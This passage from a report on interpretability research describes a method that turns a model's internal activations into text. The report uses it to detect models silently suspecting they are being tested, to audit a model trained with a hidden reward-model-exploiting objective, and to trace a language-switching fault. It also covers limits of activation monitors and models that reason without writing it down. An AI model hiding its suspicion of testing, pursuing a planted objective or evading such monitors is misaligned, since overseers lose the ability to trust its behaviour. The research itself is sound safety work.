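where $h$ is the original set of activations, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. The two copies could have developed a private code, but this is unlikely because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. Researchers can check claims about what the model has read against the text itself, and a substantial share of these claims were false, especially in their details. They can't check claims about what the model suspects or intends in this way.

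The team therefore tested whether the descriptions change in the expected direction, looking for signs that the model suspects it is being tested. These signs appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and tended to become rarer when the team made the tests more realistic. They appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model's written responses never mentioned the suspicion. The team based the 5% threshold on ordinary coding sessions. The method flagged 2 of 50 such sessions, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 14%. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the method found fewer signs of suspicion than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the method sampled only 50 points in each long response.

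Like the evidence for the El Niño network, these results support the method only indirectly. Change in the expected direction is also a weak standard, because a method that detected only the style of test questions might produce some of the same changes. The team partly addressed this by altering the model's internal representation of being tested, which also moved the results in the expected direction.

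With this method, a language model acting as the auditor could also find the planted objective without access to any training data, which the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools. However, the translating copy started from the audited model, so it had also learned from the invented documents. Translations from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea of exploiting reward models. The audits give no false-alarm rate, because they covered only this one model and the auditor was asked to explain its misalignment.

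In one case where nobody had planted the fault, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The team suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. This is good evidence that the method can help find the source of a wrong reason that arose naturally. But the team already knew from the odd replies that something was wrong, and a correct answer reached through a hidden shortcut would not have alerted them.

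The method uses about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each description, so covering every point becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Demand for such tools is growing because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Published results on hints mostly concern older models, so they may overstate how much the newest models' written reasoning reveals.

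In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work with nearer-term benefits. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use, built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
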